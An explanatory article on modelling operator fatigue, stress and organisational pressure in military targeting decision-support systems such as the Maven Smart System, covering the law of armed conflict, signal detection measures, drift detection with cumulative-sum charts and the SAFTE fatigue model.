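# Modelling fatigue, stress and organisational pressure in military decision-support systems

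## Decision-support systems in targeting and the people who use them

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or interprets information and may recommend an action, while a person makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems for supply, maintenance and wargaming, and increasingly to find, rank and recommend targets. The people who act on the output work in shifts, often at night, sometimes under threat and usually under orders to be quick. Modelling fatigue, stress and organisational pressure in these systems means using equations or rules to describe how such conditions affect people's decisions, so that designers can plan for operators who are tired, stressed or under pressure. The hope is that this will reduce deaths from unnecessary force.

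*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the functions of decision-support software into three. The software can describe a situation, for instance by filtering reports and flagging the relevant ones; forecast, for instance by predicting enemy troop movements; and prescribe, by nominating targets or presenting a best course of action. One system may do any or all of these. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), the Patriot and Aegis air defences of the 1980s already contained expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Newer systems use machine learning, including large language models, to combine many streams of data at once. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,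 2026) gives as current examples Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants, and Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva.

Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without further human input once a person activates it. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun point out that such weapons operate only during a mission, whereas decision-support systems can play a part from the first planning to the review of the damage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Safety therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard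 what the software shows them, and a person who has been awake for twenty hours may do that less well than a rested one.

The line between decision support and autonomous engagement blurs in practice. A Patriot battery in manual mode leaves the decision to engage with the operator, but in "auto-fire" mode it engages the selected target by itself. How much the person still decides is also disputed. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) reject the common description of these systems as mere aids. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that the software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can displace people from decisions that carry legal weight. Even a modest tool that ranks targets has some of this effect, because the ranking determines which candidates an officer will consider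 first and which may get no attention.

### One strike through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence in which a force finds, identifies, assesses, approves and strikes a target, then reviews the result. Doctrines divide it differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of these versions into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the effect. The phases loop back and overlap, so a decision to use force that ends in the third phase may have begun in the first.

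In a fictional case, rockets are hitting a port, and the force holding it suspects that the launchers come from a warehouse at the edge of a nearby town.

The commander first sets the aim, which is to stop the launches within a week and leave the town's power and water running. Software contributes little at this stage, and Blanchard and Bruun judge that meaningful support for such higher-order intent is still more an aspiration than a fact. Haste can still make the aim less precise. A commander with ten minutes for the task might write "destroy the rocket network", which would give everyone further down the chain of command a looser idea of what counts as part of that network.

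Next, a sensor analyst watches drone video of the warehouse. A computer-vision model draws a box round a truck and labels it a launcher, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. In the eleventh hour of a night shift, the analyst may confirm a label they would have questioned in the first hour, or may miss the family in the yard, whom the model did not mark.

An intelligence officer then builds the case. The system pulls intercepted calls, older imagery and informants' reports into one file and puts the warehouse near the top of the target list. It may not show that three of the reports trace back to the same informant. Finding that out takes patience, and an officer with forty files due by morning has little. Planners match a weapon to the building, using software that estimates the blast and lists what stands nearby. A legal adviser reads the file and advises whether the warehouse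 is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable under the law of armed conflict. The adviser mostly sees what others have put in the file. A well-rested adviser might ask when anyone last checked the school across the road. The commander approves the strike, refuses it or sends the file back, and a crowded schedule makes sending it back the hardest of the three.

How long this takes depends on the kind of strike. For planned air attacks, US doctrine allows 72 hours between the commander's guidance and the day of execution. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco break that down into overlapping stages, including 24 hours to develop and nominate targets, 30 to match weapons and aircraft to them, and six to write the orders. Unplanned targets go through a separate process, dynamic targeting, in which people have to make the same judgements in much less time.

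The slow process has its own dangers. Staff have done much of the planning in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. If staff move a building from the target list to the no-strike list, but a planner is still using yesterday's copy, aircraft may bomb it. A single shared database could prevent this error, which tired people are prone to make when they update lists by hand. The software can therefore prevent some human errors while creating opportunities for others.

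In the execution phase, an aircraft is overhead and the system keeps updating the target's position. If a bus stops outside the warehouse, somebody has to notice it and speak up, and the officer running the strike has to listen. People under stress may mistake the passengers for more fighters, or, if they are in a hurry, they may think that the aircraft has fuel for only one pass and that the launcher will be gone in an hour.

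After the strike, an analyst compares images taken before and after it, and the software drafts a damage report. If the analyst, at the end of a shift, signs the report with the words "no civilian casualties observed" without checking whether the camera could have seen any, the next round of targeting starts from that report. The commander's approval also rested on the work of at least four other people, so a model that represented only the commander's fatigue would miss most of the points at which this strike could have gone differently.

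### The Maven Smart System

The main real-world example of these systems is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses in all its combatant commands, the headquarters that run its operations. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main contractor. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

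The system centres on an on-screen map that combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. The deployment at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and mark possible targets on the user's screen with yellow boxes. The user can select a target to see which aircraft or artillery could reach it. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks these options, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections from one to the next by hand. The manual process was slow, but it may also have given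 someone a reason to look at each detection again.

Adding large language models lets operators question the data in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Until recently Anthropic supplied these models, but it fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over contractual limits on military use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on the planned switch. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, declared it complete in an interview covered by Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Sankar said the change had no operational impact, but it could still matter to operators, because those who have learned where one model tends to go wrong will have to learn this again for its replacement.

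The best-known figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 and which many regard as the most efficient in US history. The finding rests on interviews and on observation of an exercise, and it compares a cell in training, firing live rounds at practice targets, with one at war. The figure is a ratio of staff numbers, although Kahn and colleagues cite the same work for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target.

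Claims about speed have weaker support. An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. CSIS repeats the claim and holds that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives figures only for speed. An error rate, or a count of wrong detections that operators caught, would help to test the claim about rigour.

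Army leaders want to go further. Probasco describes their aim as 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. If a cell of 20 shared that load equally and each decision needed only one person, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, hour after hour. Nobody has reported a cell working at that rate, and real decisions involve several people, which would leave less time for each. But the calculation gives an idea of the conditions a designer may have to plan for.

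By late 2026 Maven had become ordinary equipment. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September, and who linked the rise to the campaign against Iran. In March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered that the system become a programme of record, a formally approved purchase in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has been opening accounts for authorised personnel at every level of command since 1 October, and that Palantir's contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Poland signed a contract for the software in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making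 with AI*). The 100,000 users are by no means all targeting staff, since Maven also holds troop records and supply data, and nobody has published how many of them help to decide on strikes.

### Human factors and models of people

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention, as part of the promise of AI, that it needs no sleep and does not succumb to human stressors, but the people who approve its output are still subject to fatigue and stress. Human factors are the properties of people, tasks and organisations that affect how well people perform with a system. They operate at three levels. The first is the individual's state, such as how long an analyst has been awake or how frightened a crew member is. The second is the interaction with the machine, which covers what the screen shows, in what order, and how readily the user accepts it. The third is the organisation, which sets the rosters, tempo,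 orders and habits.

A single mistake can have causes in the person, the display and the organisation. For example, an analyst who has slept badly might confirm the wrong truck after seeing the label "launcher" on the screen before looking at the vehicle. The watch might also be two people short, under a supervisor who counts confirmations per hour. More sleep would address the first cause and a different display the second, but neither would change how the supervisor runs the watch.

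Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's list of risks is strongest on the second and third levels. It includes automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a computer's answer, and the temptation to skip cross-checks because the system has supposedly done them. It also includes pressure from leaders who see the software move information quickly and conclude that human judgement also needs fewer people and less time. The list omits fatigue, which is a gap because a smaller cell has fewer colleagues to catch the errors an exhausted member misses.

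Designers can use a model of people in two ways. The first is to simulate personnel while designing or testing a system. Before anyone installs the software, a team could run a simulated night watch through the warehouse case thousands of times, varying hours awake, number of files and time allowed, to see at which step wrong approvals are most common. The team might then add a second reviewer at that step or allow more time. If the model is right about people in general, it can show that the 4 a.m. handover is a bad point for a final check even if it is wrong about any particular analyst.

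The other use is to estimate a real operator's state while the system runs. The software might take in a sleep log, the length of the shift, reaction times or heart rate, and infer that an analyst is probably too tired to judge alone. It could then slow the queue or call for a second opinion. This use is much harder because the model has to be right about one person on one night. If it wrongly rates an exhausted analyst as alert, the strike goes ahead with false assurance about that analyst's judgement. The opposite error removes a capable analyst from a cell that may have few to spare. The estimate also creates a record of an individual's condition, which a superior may want to read for reasons unrelated to the strike.

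## What counts as unnecessary lethal force, and how to measure a drift toward it

A designer who models fatigue or pressure in a targeting cell needs to define the harm the model should prevent and have a way to tell whether it is becoming more common. That harm is unnecessary lethal force, meaning lethal force against someone who was not a lawful target, or lethal force that a feasible, less harmful option would have made needless. The law of armed conflict determines who is a lawful target. The part of the definition about less harmful options goes further than some lawyers think the law does.

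### The legal rules

The main text is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its rule of distinction requires the parties to a war to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants gain protection when they surrender, fall into enemy hands or are too badly wounded or ill to defend themselves, provided they do not attempt a hostile act or try to escape. In the warehouse case, the soldiers loading the rockets are lawful targets, but the family in the yard is not.

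Proportionality concerns harm to people who are not the target of an attack. The treaty prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It does not specify how much advantage justifies how much harm. A strike that kills bystanders can therefore be lawful, and the test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, regardless of the actual death toll.

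Attackers must take precautions to get these judgements right. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians least. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that attackers must exhaust these precautions before and during the weighing of proportionality. On that reading, staff cannot excuse an avoidable death by showing that the total civilian harm was not excessive. Fatigue and haste threaten this rule most directly, because a second look at the video and a call to check a source are the easiest steps to skip.

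Military necessity limits force as well as permitting it. According to the British military manual, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) quotes in its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, necessity permits only the force that a party needs to achieve the legitimate purpose of the conflict, and only if the law does not otherwise prohibit it. A commander therefore cannot plead necessity for an attack that breaks another rule.

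The treaty had 175 ratifications as of June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. Some of the rules still bind these states as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) lists as customary the duties to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions.

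### Three hard cases

Suppose analysts watch the warehouse for days and check every source, but the "launcher" they finally strike turns out to be a drilling rig. If they did everything feasible, they probably broke no rule, since lawfulness depends on what people knew and did. The driver's death was still unnecessary, because the definition is based on what happened and the driver was not a lawful target. An organisation that records only violations will learn nothing from its reasonable mistakes, and there may be many of them.

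Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, find considerable support in international case law for treating recklessness as sufficient for some war crimes. An attacker is reckless if they know that civilians may die and accept that risk. Negligence, where the attacker should have known of the risk but did not, is not enough. The International Criminal Court generally sets a higher bar, requiring intent and knowledge.

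One of their cases is a September 2015 strike on two houses in Mosul that killed four civilians. The targeting staff had seen up to seven men outside, some of whom opened and closed a gate for arriving cars. They had seen no weapons, but the military's later review noted that this would not have seemed unusual, since Islamic State fighters avoided displaying them. The absence of weapons did not count in favour of the people in the houses, though the presence of weapons would have counted against them.

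The law is less settled when soldiers kill a fighter they could have captured. The ICRC's guidance gives the example of an insurgent commander who leaves weapons and uniform behind to visit relatives in government-held territory. The commander remains a lawful target, but the police may be able to make an arrest. The guidance concludes that force must not exceed what is actually necessary in the circumstances. The experts the ICRC consulted disagreed sharply. Some held that soldiers may kill only where they cannot capture, and others that the law of armed conflict contains no such duty. None claimed that soldiers must run extra risks to spare an enemy fighter, or that they may kill one when there is manifestly no need. Israel's High Court has ruled that soldiers may not attack a civilian who is taking part in hostilities if they can use a less harmful means, though it added that an arrest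 may be impossible, or too dangerous for the soldiers or for people nearby.

Under the definition used here, a killing is unnecessary if capture was feasible without added risk to soldiers or bystanders, whichever group of experts is right about the law. The ICRC expects such restraint to make little difference in large battles and more where a force controls the area. If a strike on a lawful target kills people on a bus, and the crew could have waited for the bus to leave, those deaths were also unnecessary. Bystander deaths are unnecessary too if the expected harm was excessive, because the crew could have held fire. A proportionate strike with no better alternative falls outside the definition, even if civilians die.

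The last case is a person whose status is in doubt, whom the treaty treats as a civilian. Until 2023, the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual said that customary law contained no such presumption, and that having one might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. A revision that July told commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, and added that being a "military-aged male" is not enough on its own to override the presumption. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Michael Meier, a US Army legal adviser, welcomed the change but wrote that no serious commentator thinks the presumption applies whenever there is any doubt.

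According to the ICRC, how much doubt is enough depends on the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to either side. These factors don't set a numerical threshold, so a frightened or hurried officer can come to demand less evidence without breaking any written rule.

Uncertain status also makes it harder to count civilian deaths afterwards. Hathaway and Khan describe a 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria, after which US Central Command reported 16 dead fighters and four dead civilians. It did not classify another 60 dead as civilians, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. Civilians were 5% of the dead if all 60 were fighters, and 80% if none were. A measure of unnecessary force needs a separate category for unresolved cases, or the result will depend mostly on how officials labelled them.

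### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a standard way for psychologists to describe decisions like the sensor analyst's, in which a person sorts uncertain cases into two kinds. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts among its uses. In targeting, when the analyst calls someone a combatant, the decision is a hit if the person is a combatant and a false alarm if the person is a civilian. "Combatant" here means anyone who is a lawful target at that moment.

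The theory assumes that each person on the screen gives the analyst a weaker or stronger impression of threat. Combatants usually give stronger impressions than civilians, but a civilian carrying a shovel may look more threatening than a fighter drinking tea. Plotting how often each strength occurs for each group gives two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the analyst cannot tell the groups apart.

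The decision criterion is the strength of impression above which the analyst says "combatant". Its measure, c, is the distance from the point midway between the two curves. At c = 0 the criterion is at the midpoint. A negative c means that the analyst is readier to say "combatant", and a positive c means that the analyst wants more evidence. Both measures follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

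c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, because half the curve lies below its centre, and z(0.841) is 1, because 84.1% lies below a point one standard deviation above the centre.

Suppose that 100 combatants and 900 civilians pass in front of a cell's cameras, and that the analysts have a d′ of 2. At c = 0, the criterion is one standard deviation above the civilians' average and one below the combatants'. The analysts correctly identify 84 of the 100 combatants, but they also misidentify 143 of the 900 civilians (15.9%) as combatants.

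If the criterion slips to c = −0.15, the hit rate rises from 84.1% to 87.5% and the false-alarm rate from 15.9% to 19.8%. The analysts correctly identify about three more combatants, but they also misidentify about 35 more civilians as combatants. The second increase is so much larger mainly because there are nine times as many civilians as combatants. The analysts might not notice a shift as small as 0.15 standard deviations in their own judgement.

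The false-alarm rate alone would not distinguish analysts who had become readier to see combatants from analysts who had become worse at telling combatants from non-combatants. If c had stayed at 0 and sensitivity had fallen from 2 to 1.7, the false-alarm rate would also have been 19.8%, but the hit rate would have dropped to 80.2%. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar problem in factories, where inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion, and remedies designed for that would fail if their sensitivity had declined.

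### What the theory leaves out

There is no moral reason to prefer the midpoint. At c = 0 in the example, 63% of the people whom the analysts call combatants are civilians. A better criterion can be calculated only after someone has decided how bad each error is. The best value of c is ln(β)/d′, where β is the number of civilians per combatant multiplied by how many times worse it is to misidentify a civilian than to miss a combatant. If the two errors are equally bad, β is 9 and c should be about 1.1. The analysts would then misidentify 16 civilians and find 46 combatants. If misidentifying a civilian is ten times as bad, c should be about 2.25, and they would misidentify fewer than one civilian on average but find only 11 combatants. The law does not specify how much worse one error is than the other, and commanders are unlikely to write down a ratio.

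People adjust their criterion to the stakes and their instructions. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. By analogy, a stricter rule on doubtful status might protect civilians by making staff more cautious, but it would not make staff better at recognising them.

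Real targeting staff also have more than two options. They can keep watching, ask for another sensor, warn the people below, send a patrol or wait until the road is clear. Some of these options improve sensitivity, and others avoid the need to kill even when the identification is right. An analyst with a high d′ and a cautious c can still take part in an unnecessary killing if nobody considers capture. Misidentification also does not always lead to a death, because a lawyer or commander may still stop the strike.

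d′ and the criterion separate cleanly only if both curves are bell-shaped with the same spread. Otherwise, d′ may appear to change when only the criterion has moved. Yes-or-no answers cannot show whether the spreads are equal, but ratings can, so a cell could ask its analysts to rate their confidence on a six-point scale.

### What drift is

Drift is the gradual movement of practice away from the intended standard, in steps that each seem normal to the people taking them. For example, a cell's standard might be to watch a building for an hour before confirming that no civilians are inside. After weeks in which the last twenty minutes show nothing new, the team stops watching after forty. By summer it watches for only ten minutes, and new arrivals learn that this is how long the check takes, although nobody ever proposed ten minutes.

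Drift means that practice gets worse over time, so neither a single error, however terrible, nor a steady run of errors is enough to show it. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after observers mistook ordinary acts, such as loading a package carefully into a car, for signs of an attack plot. That strike alone cannot show whether practice was getting worse, although an investigation may find that it was. Hathaway and Khan argue that many US mistakes come from lasting faults in the system. If those faults were as bad at the start of a campaign as at the end, practice was poor but did not get worse.

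Chance variation can look like drift. Suppose a cell assesses 50 civilians a week and misidentifies 4% of them, or two in an average week. Even if that error rate stays constant, the cell will misidentify four or more in about one week out of seven. A supervisor who reacts to every such week will mostly be reacting to chance.

An openly decided change in the rules of engagement, the orders governing when troops may use force, is a separate case. If a commander sets the required observation time at twenty minutes, staff who watch for twenty minutes are following the standard. The order may still be unlawful or cause needless deaths, but there is a record of who gave it and when, and others can challenge it. To stop such orders from hiding a long-term drift, an organisation could compare practice with both its current rules and its original ones.

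### Detecting drift

The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it proves nothing by itself. This table continues the invented example, with 1,000 people assessed in each row.

| What changed | Combatants present | Combatants identified | Civilians misidentified | Share called combatants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 100 | 84 | 143 | 22.7% |
| Criterion falls to −0.15 | 100 | 87 | 178 | 26.5% |
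| Sensitivity falls to 1.7 | 100 | 80 | 178 | 25.8% |
| Better nominations | 156 | 131 | 134 | 26.5% |

Each change raises the rate by three or four points. In the last row, the analysts have not changed, but the software, or the intelligence behind it, has given them more real combatants to review, and they misidentify fewer civilians than before. Conversely, worse nominations can hold the approval rate steady while the staff become less careful.

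Counts of civilian casualties are closer to what matters, but they depend on how well a military investigates itself, so a fall in the official count could mean fewer deaths or less thorough investigation. Khan obtained more than 1,300 US assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, and the military had accepted only a little over 200 as credible. Misidentification played a part in 4% of the cases it accepted, but was a major factor in 17% of incidents at the sites that the *New York Times* visited. Those figures come from different sets of strikes, so the gap is only a rough guide to what the military missed. In August 2026 the Department of Defense acknowledged that its operations in 2025 had killed 153 civilians and injured 243, but Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian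 Protection Gaps*, say that dozens of victims remain unaccounted for.

A better method is to mix test cases with known answers into the ordinary work. The cell might use old recordings in which people on the ground later established who was present, with safeguards so that no test case can lead to a real strike. The set must include both civilians and combatants, because calculating d′ and c requires both rates. It must also look like the rest of the queue, because analysts who recognise a test will take more care over it. Detecting small changes requires many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 15.9% to 19.8% at the usual level of statistical significance, a cell would need about 1,500 civilian test cases before the change and 1,500 after it.

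Test cases will be simpler than some real files, so the organisation should also have people review a sample of real decisions without seeing what the first person decided. Reviewers who know a colleague approved a target may look for reasons to agree. The sample should include both approved and rejected targets, and some files from a year earlier. If reviewers approve old files that their predecessors rejected on the same evidence, the standard has probably moved. Some of the reviewers should come from outside the unit, because colleagues who have drifted together will agree with one another. After Baghuz, the ground unit that had ordered the strike also assessed the civilian casualties.

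Radiology offers a precedent for repeat review. In 1949 the radiologist Garland pointed out that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, and researchers later found that this was partly because they used different criteria. Radiologists were then told to read all the images with a low criterion for calling an image positive, and to re-examine the positive ones with a high criterion. In targeting, the first pass would only produce a list for closer examination, and the stricter pass would have to come before anyone approved a strike.

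A cumulative-sum chart can detect a slow change in weekly results. Suppose a cell assesses 50 civilian test cases a week and is expected to misidentify two. Its managers want to know if the figure doubles to four, so they choose a reference value of three, halfway between. Each week they add the number of misidentified civilians to the running sum and subtract three. If the result is negative, they set it to zero, so that a month with few errors cannot offset a later month with many. They investigate when the sum exceeds five.

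| Week | Civilians misidentified | Minus 3 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | +2 | 6 |

A rule that flagged only weeks with six or more errors would have flagged none of these weeks. The running sum passes five in week nine because the excess accumulates. If a cell's performance stayed at two errors a week, this chart would raise a false alarm about once in ten years, so an organisation that ran twenty such charts would get one roughly every six months. If the error rate doubled, the chart would take about six weeks on average to signal. A lower threshold would catch drift sooner but cause more false alarms.

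When the sum crosses the threshold, the managers have to find out why, and they can start with the combatants in the same test set. If the cell is identifying more of them than before, its criterion has probably fallen, and the managers should look at what is making analysts more willing to call someone a combatant. If it is identifying fewer, its sensitivity has probably declined, and they should check whether the images have got worse or the analysts are short of sleep.

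## Fatigue: how it is modelled and what it does to decisions to shoot

Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform caused by lost sleep, the time of day or long work. These causes often act together on a night shift, but they have different remedies. A sensor analyst who stays up all night, or sleeps five hours a night for a week, builds up a sleep deficit that only sleep will remove. An analyst who slept well during the day may still be slow at 4 a.m., because the body clock lowers alertness at that hour, and a change of shift would help more than an extra hour in bed. An analyst who has just been woken to look at a new video feed has sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, and mainly needs a little time. Hursh, Balkin and Van Dongen, in *Sleep and Performance Prediction Modeling*, put the typical recovery at about 20 minutes. A rested analyst working at noon will also get worse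 after hours at the same screen, and a break will help.

Biomathematical fatigue models use equations to predict alertness from sleep history and time of day. They account for sleep debt, the body clock and often sleep inertia, but most leave out the effect of working for a long time.

### The two-process model

Most of these models derive from the two-process model that the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély published in 1982. Mallis (2004) compared seven fatigue models and concluded that Borbély's had influenced all of them. In his model, process S is the pressure to sleep, which builds while a person is awake and decreases during sleep. Process C is the daily rhythm of the body clock, which rises and falls whether or not the person has slept.

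Borbély wanted to explain when people fall asleep and wake up. In the model, a person falls asleep when S reaches an upper limit and wakes when S drops to a lower one, and C moves both limits up and down over the day. The two processes also explain why people who have stayed up all night often feel better at ten in the morning than at five. They need sleep more by then, but C has begun to increase their alertness.

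### The SAFTE model

The Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness model (SAFTE) turns these processes into a percentage score and adds sleep inertia. *Fatigue Models for Applied Research in Warfighting* (Hursh, Redmond and colleagues, 2004) traces it to a 1980s attempt to relate artillery crews' sleep to the delivery of rounds on target. According to *Integrated Model of Fatigue and C-17 Approach and Landing Operations* (Veksler, Krusmark and colleagues), the US Air Force command that runs transport aircraft uses SAFTE, through a scheduling program called FAST, to recommend sleep times to crews.

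SAFTE represents a person's capacity for mental work as a reservoir that holds 2,880 units when the person is fully rested. Each minute awake removes half a unit, so an hour removes 30 units, or about 1%, and four days without sleep would empty the reservoir. The rate comes from an experiment in which people went without sleep for 72 hours, and their output of correct answers in mental arithmetic fell by about 25% a day.

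Sleep refills the reservoir at a rate that depends on how empty it is and on the time of day:

refill per minute = 0.0026564 × (2,880 − R) − 0.55b

Here R is the number of units left in the reservoir and b is the state of the body clock, which is high in the evening and negative in the small hours. The emptier the reservoir, the faster it fills, up to a ceiling of 4.4 units a minute. The second part of the equation makes sleep in the small hours more restorative than sleep in the early evening. The reservoir doesn't fill during the first five minutes after a person falls asleep, so someone who wakes twelve times an hour recovers nothing. This matches experiments in which people whose sleep was disturbed at that rate did as badly as people who had not slept.

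The body clock is the sum of two waves:

b = cos[2π(T − 18)/24] + 0.5 cos[4π(T − 21)/24]

T is the time on the 24-hour clock. The first wave repeats once a day. The second is half as high and repeats every 12 hours, which helps produce the dip in alertness that many people notice in the early afternoon. Together they peak at about 20:00 and are lowest at about 04:00.

The model then adds everything up:

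effectiveness (%) = 100R/2,880 + b × [7 + 5 × (2,880 − R)/2,880] − inertia

The bracket makes the clock matter more as the reservoir empties. One unit of b moves the score by 7 points in a rested person and would move it by 12 if the reservoir were empty. Inertia starts at 5 points on waking and shrinks as 5e^(−0.04t/s), where t is the number of minutes since waking and s is the refill rate just before waking. After an ordinary night, s is about 1 and roughly 2 points remain after 20 minutes. A person with a large sleep debt might have an s of 3, which would leave nearly 4 points at the same time. The model drops the term after two hours.

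### An analyst's night in numbers

Suppose an analyst wakes at 07:00 with a full reservoir, works through the day, and then covers the night watch. The published parameters give these scores.

| Time | Hours awake | Reservoir | Clock term (points) | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 3 | 96.9% | −0.5 | 96.4% |
| 14:00 | 7 | 92.7% | +0.5 | 93.2% |
| 20:00 | 13 | 86.5% | +10.0 | 96.4% |
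| 04:00 | 21 | 78.1% | −10.5 | 67.6% |
| 07:00 | 24 | 75.0% | −5.9 | 69.1% |
| 20:00 | 37 | 61.5% | +11.6 | 73.1% |

After 24 hours awake, the analyst has used 720 units, which leaves 2,160, or 75%. SAFTE-FAST, the commercial version of the software, treats a reservoir of 75% or less as a sign of fatigue risk and equates it with the loss of one full night's sleep. The body-clock term then subtracts almost six more points.

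The analyst is about as effective at 20:00 as at 10:00, because the upswing of the body clock has offset the drain on the sleep reservoir. Over the next eight hours the score falls by 29 points, eight because of the reservoir and the rest because of the clock. For operational use, Veksler and colleagues class a score above 77.5% as alert and one below 70% as serious risk. The analyst drops from the first band to the last between midnight and 03:00, so a supervisor who checks on the watch at midnight may see nothing wrong.

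In the last row, even after 37 hours awake, the analyst scores higher on the second evening than at 4 a.m. on the first night. Someone in that state may well feel recovered, but their circadian rhythm is about to lower performance again, and their sleep reservoir is far emptier than on the first night.

If the analyst goes to bed at 07:00 instead, the reservoir starts to refill at about 2.3 units a minute. The first hour of sleep restores around 115 units, a little less than four hours awake would use.

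Hursh, Redmond and colleagues ran the model for a regular night worker who sleeps eight hours a day from noon. It predicted a low of 66% at around 5 a.m., compared with 86% for someone on a normal schedule. This assumes that the person sleeps for all eight hours, which shift workers seldom do in daytime. In the model, adjusting to a new schedule takes about a day and a half for each time zone when people travel east, so a targeting cell that flies six zones east needs nine days. A cell that stays where it is and moves its shifts can take up to 2.6 times as long, because daylight and social life keep pulling its members' body clocks back towards the old schedule.

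The original model predicts that when people sleep four hours a night, their lowest daily score falls to about 64% by the seventh day and then levels off, because faster refilling during sleep balances the longer hours awake. Two hours a night is too little sleep to reach this balance, and the score falls to about 19%.

An Army experiment exposed a fault in this part of the model. The researchers limited 66 people to three, five, seven or nine hours of sleep a night for a week, and then let them sleep normally for three nights. SAFTE predicted scores during the week of short sleep fairly well, but it also predicted a full recovery, and the people who had slept three or five hours did not return to their starting level. Hursh, Redmond and colleagues therefore changed the model so that the reservoir's capacity shrinks during long periods of short sleep and recovers slowly afterwards. The revised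 version accounts for 94% of the variation in the groups' average scores. A military unit may need more than three nights of normal sleep to recover from a week of short sleep.

### What the score leaves out

An effectiveness of 70% means that an analyst's mental speed is 70% of the same person's speed when rested. It does not mean that 30% of the analyst's decisions will be wrong. Modellers fit the equations mainly to results from the psychomotor vigilance test, in which people press a button as soon as a signal appears, and from short exercises such as adding and subtracting. The score includes neither sensitivity (d′) nor the decision criterion, so it cannot show whether a tired analyst will mistake more civilians for combatants.

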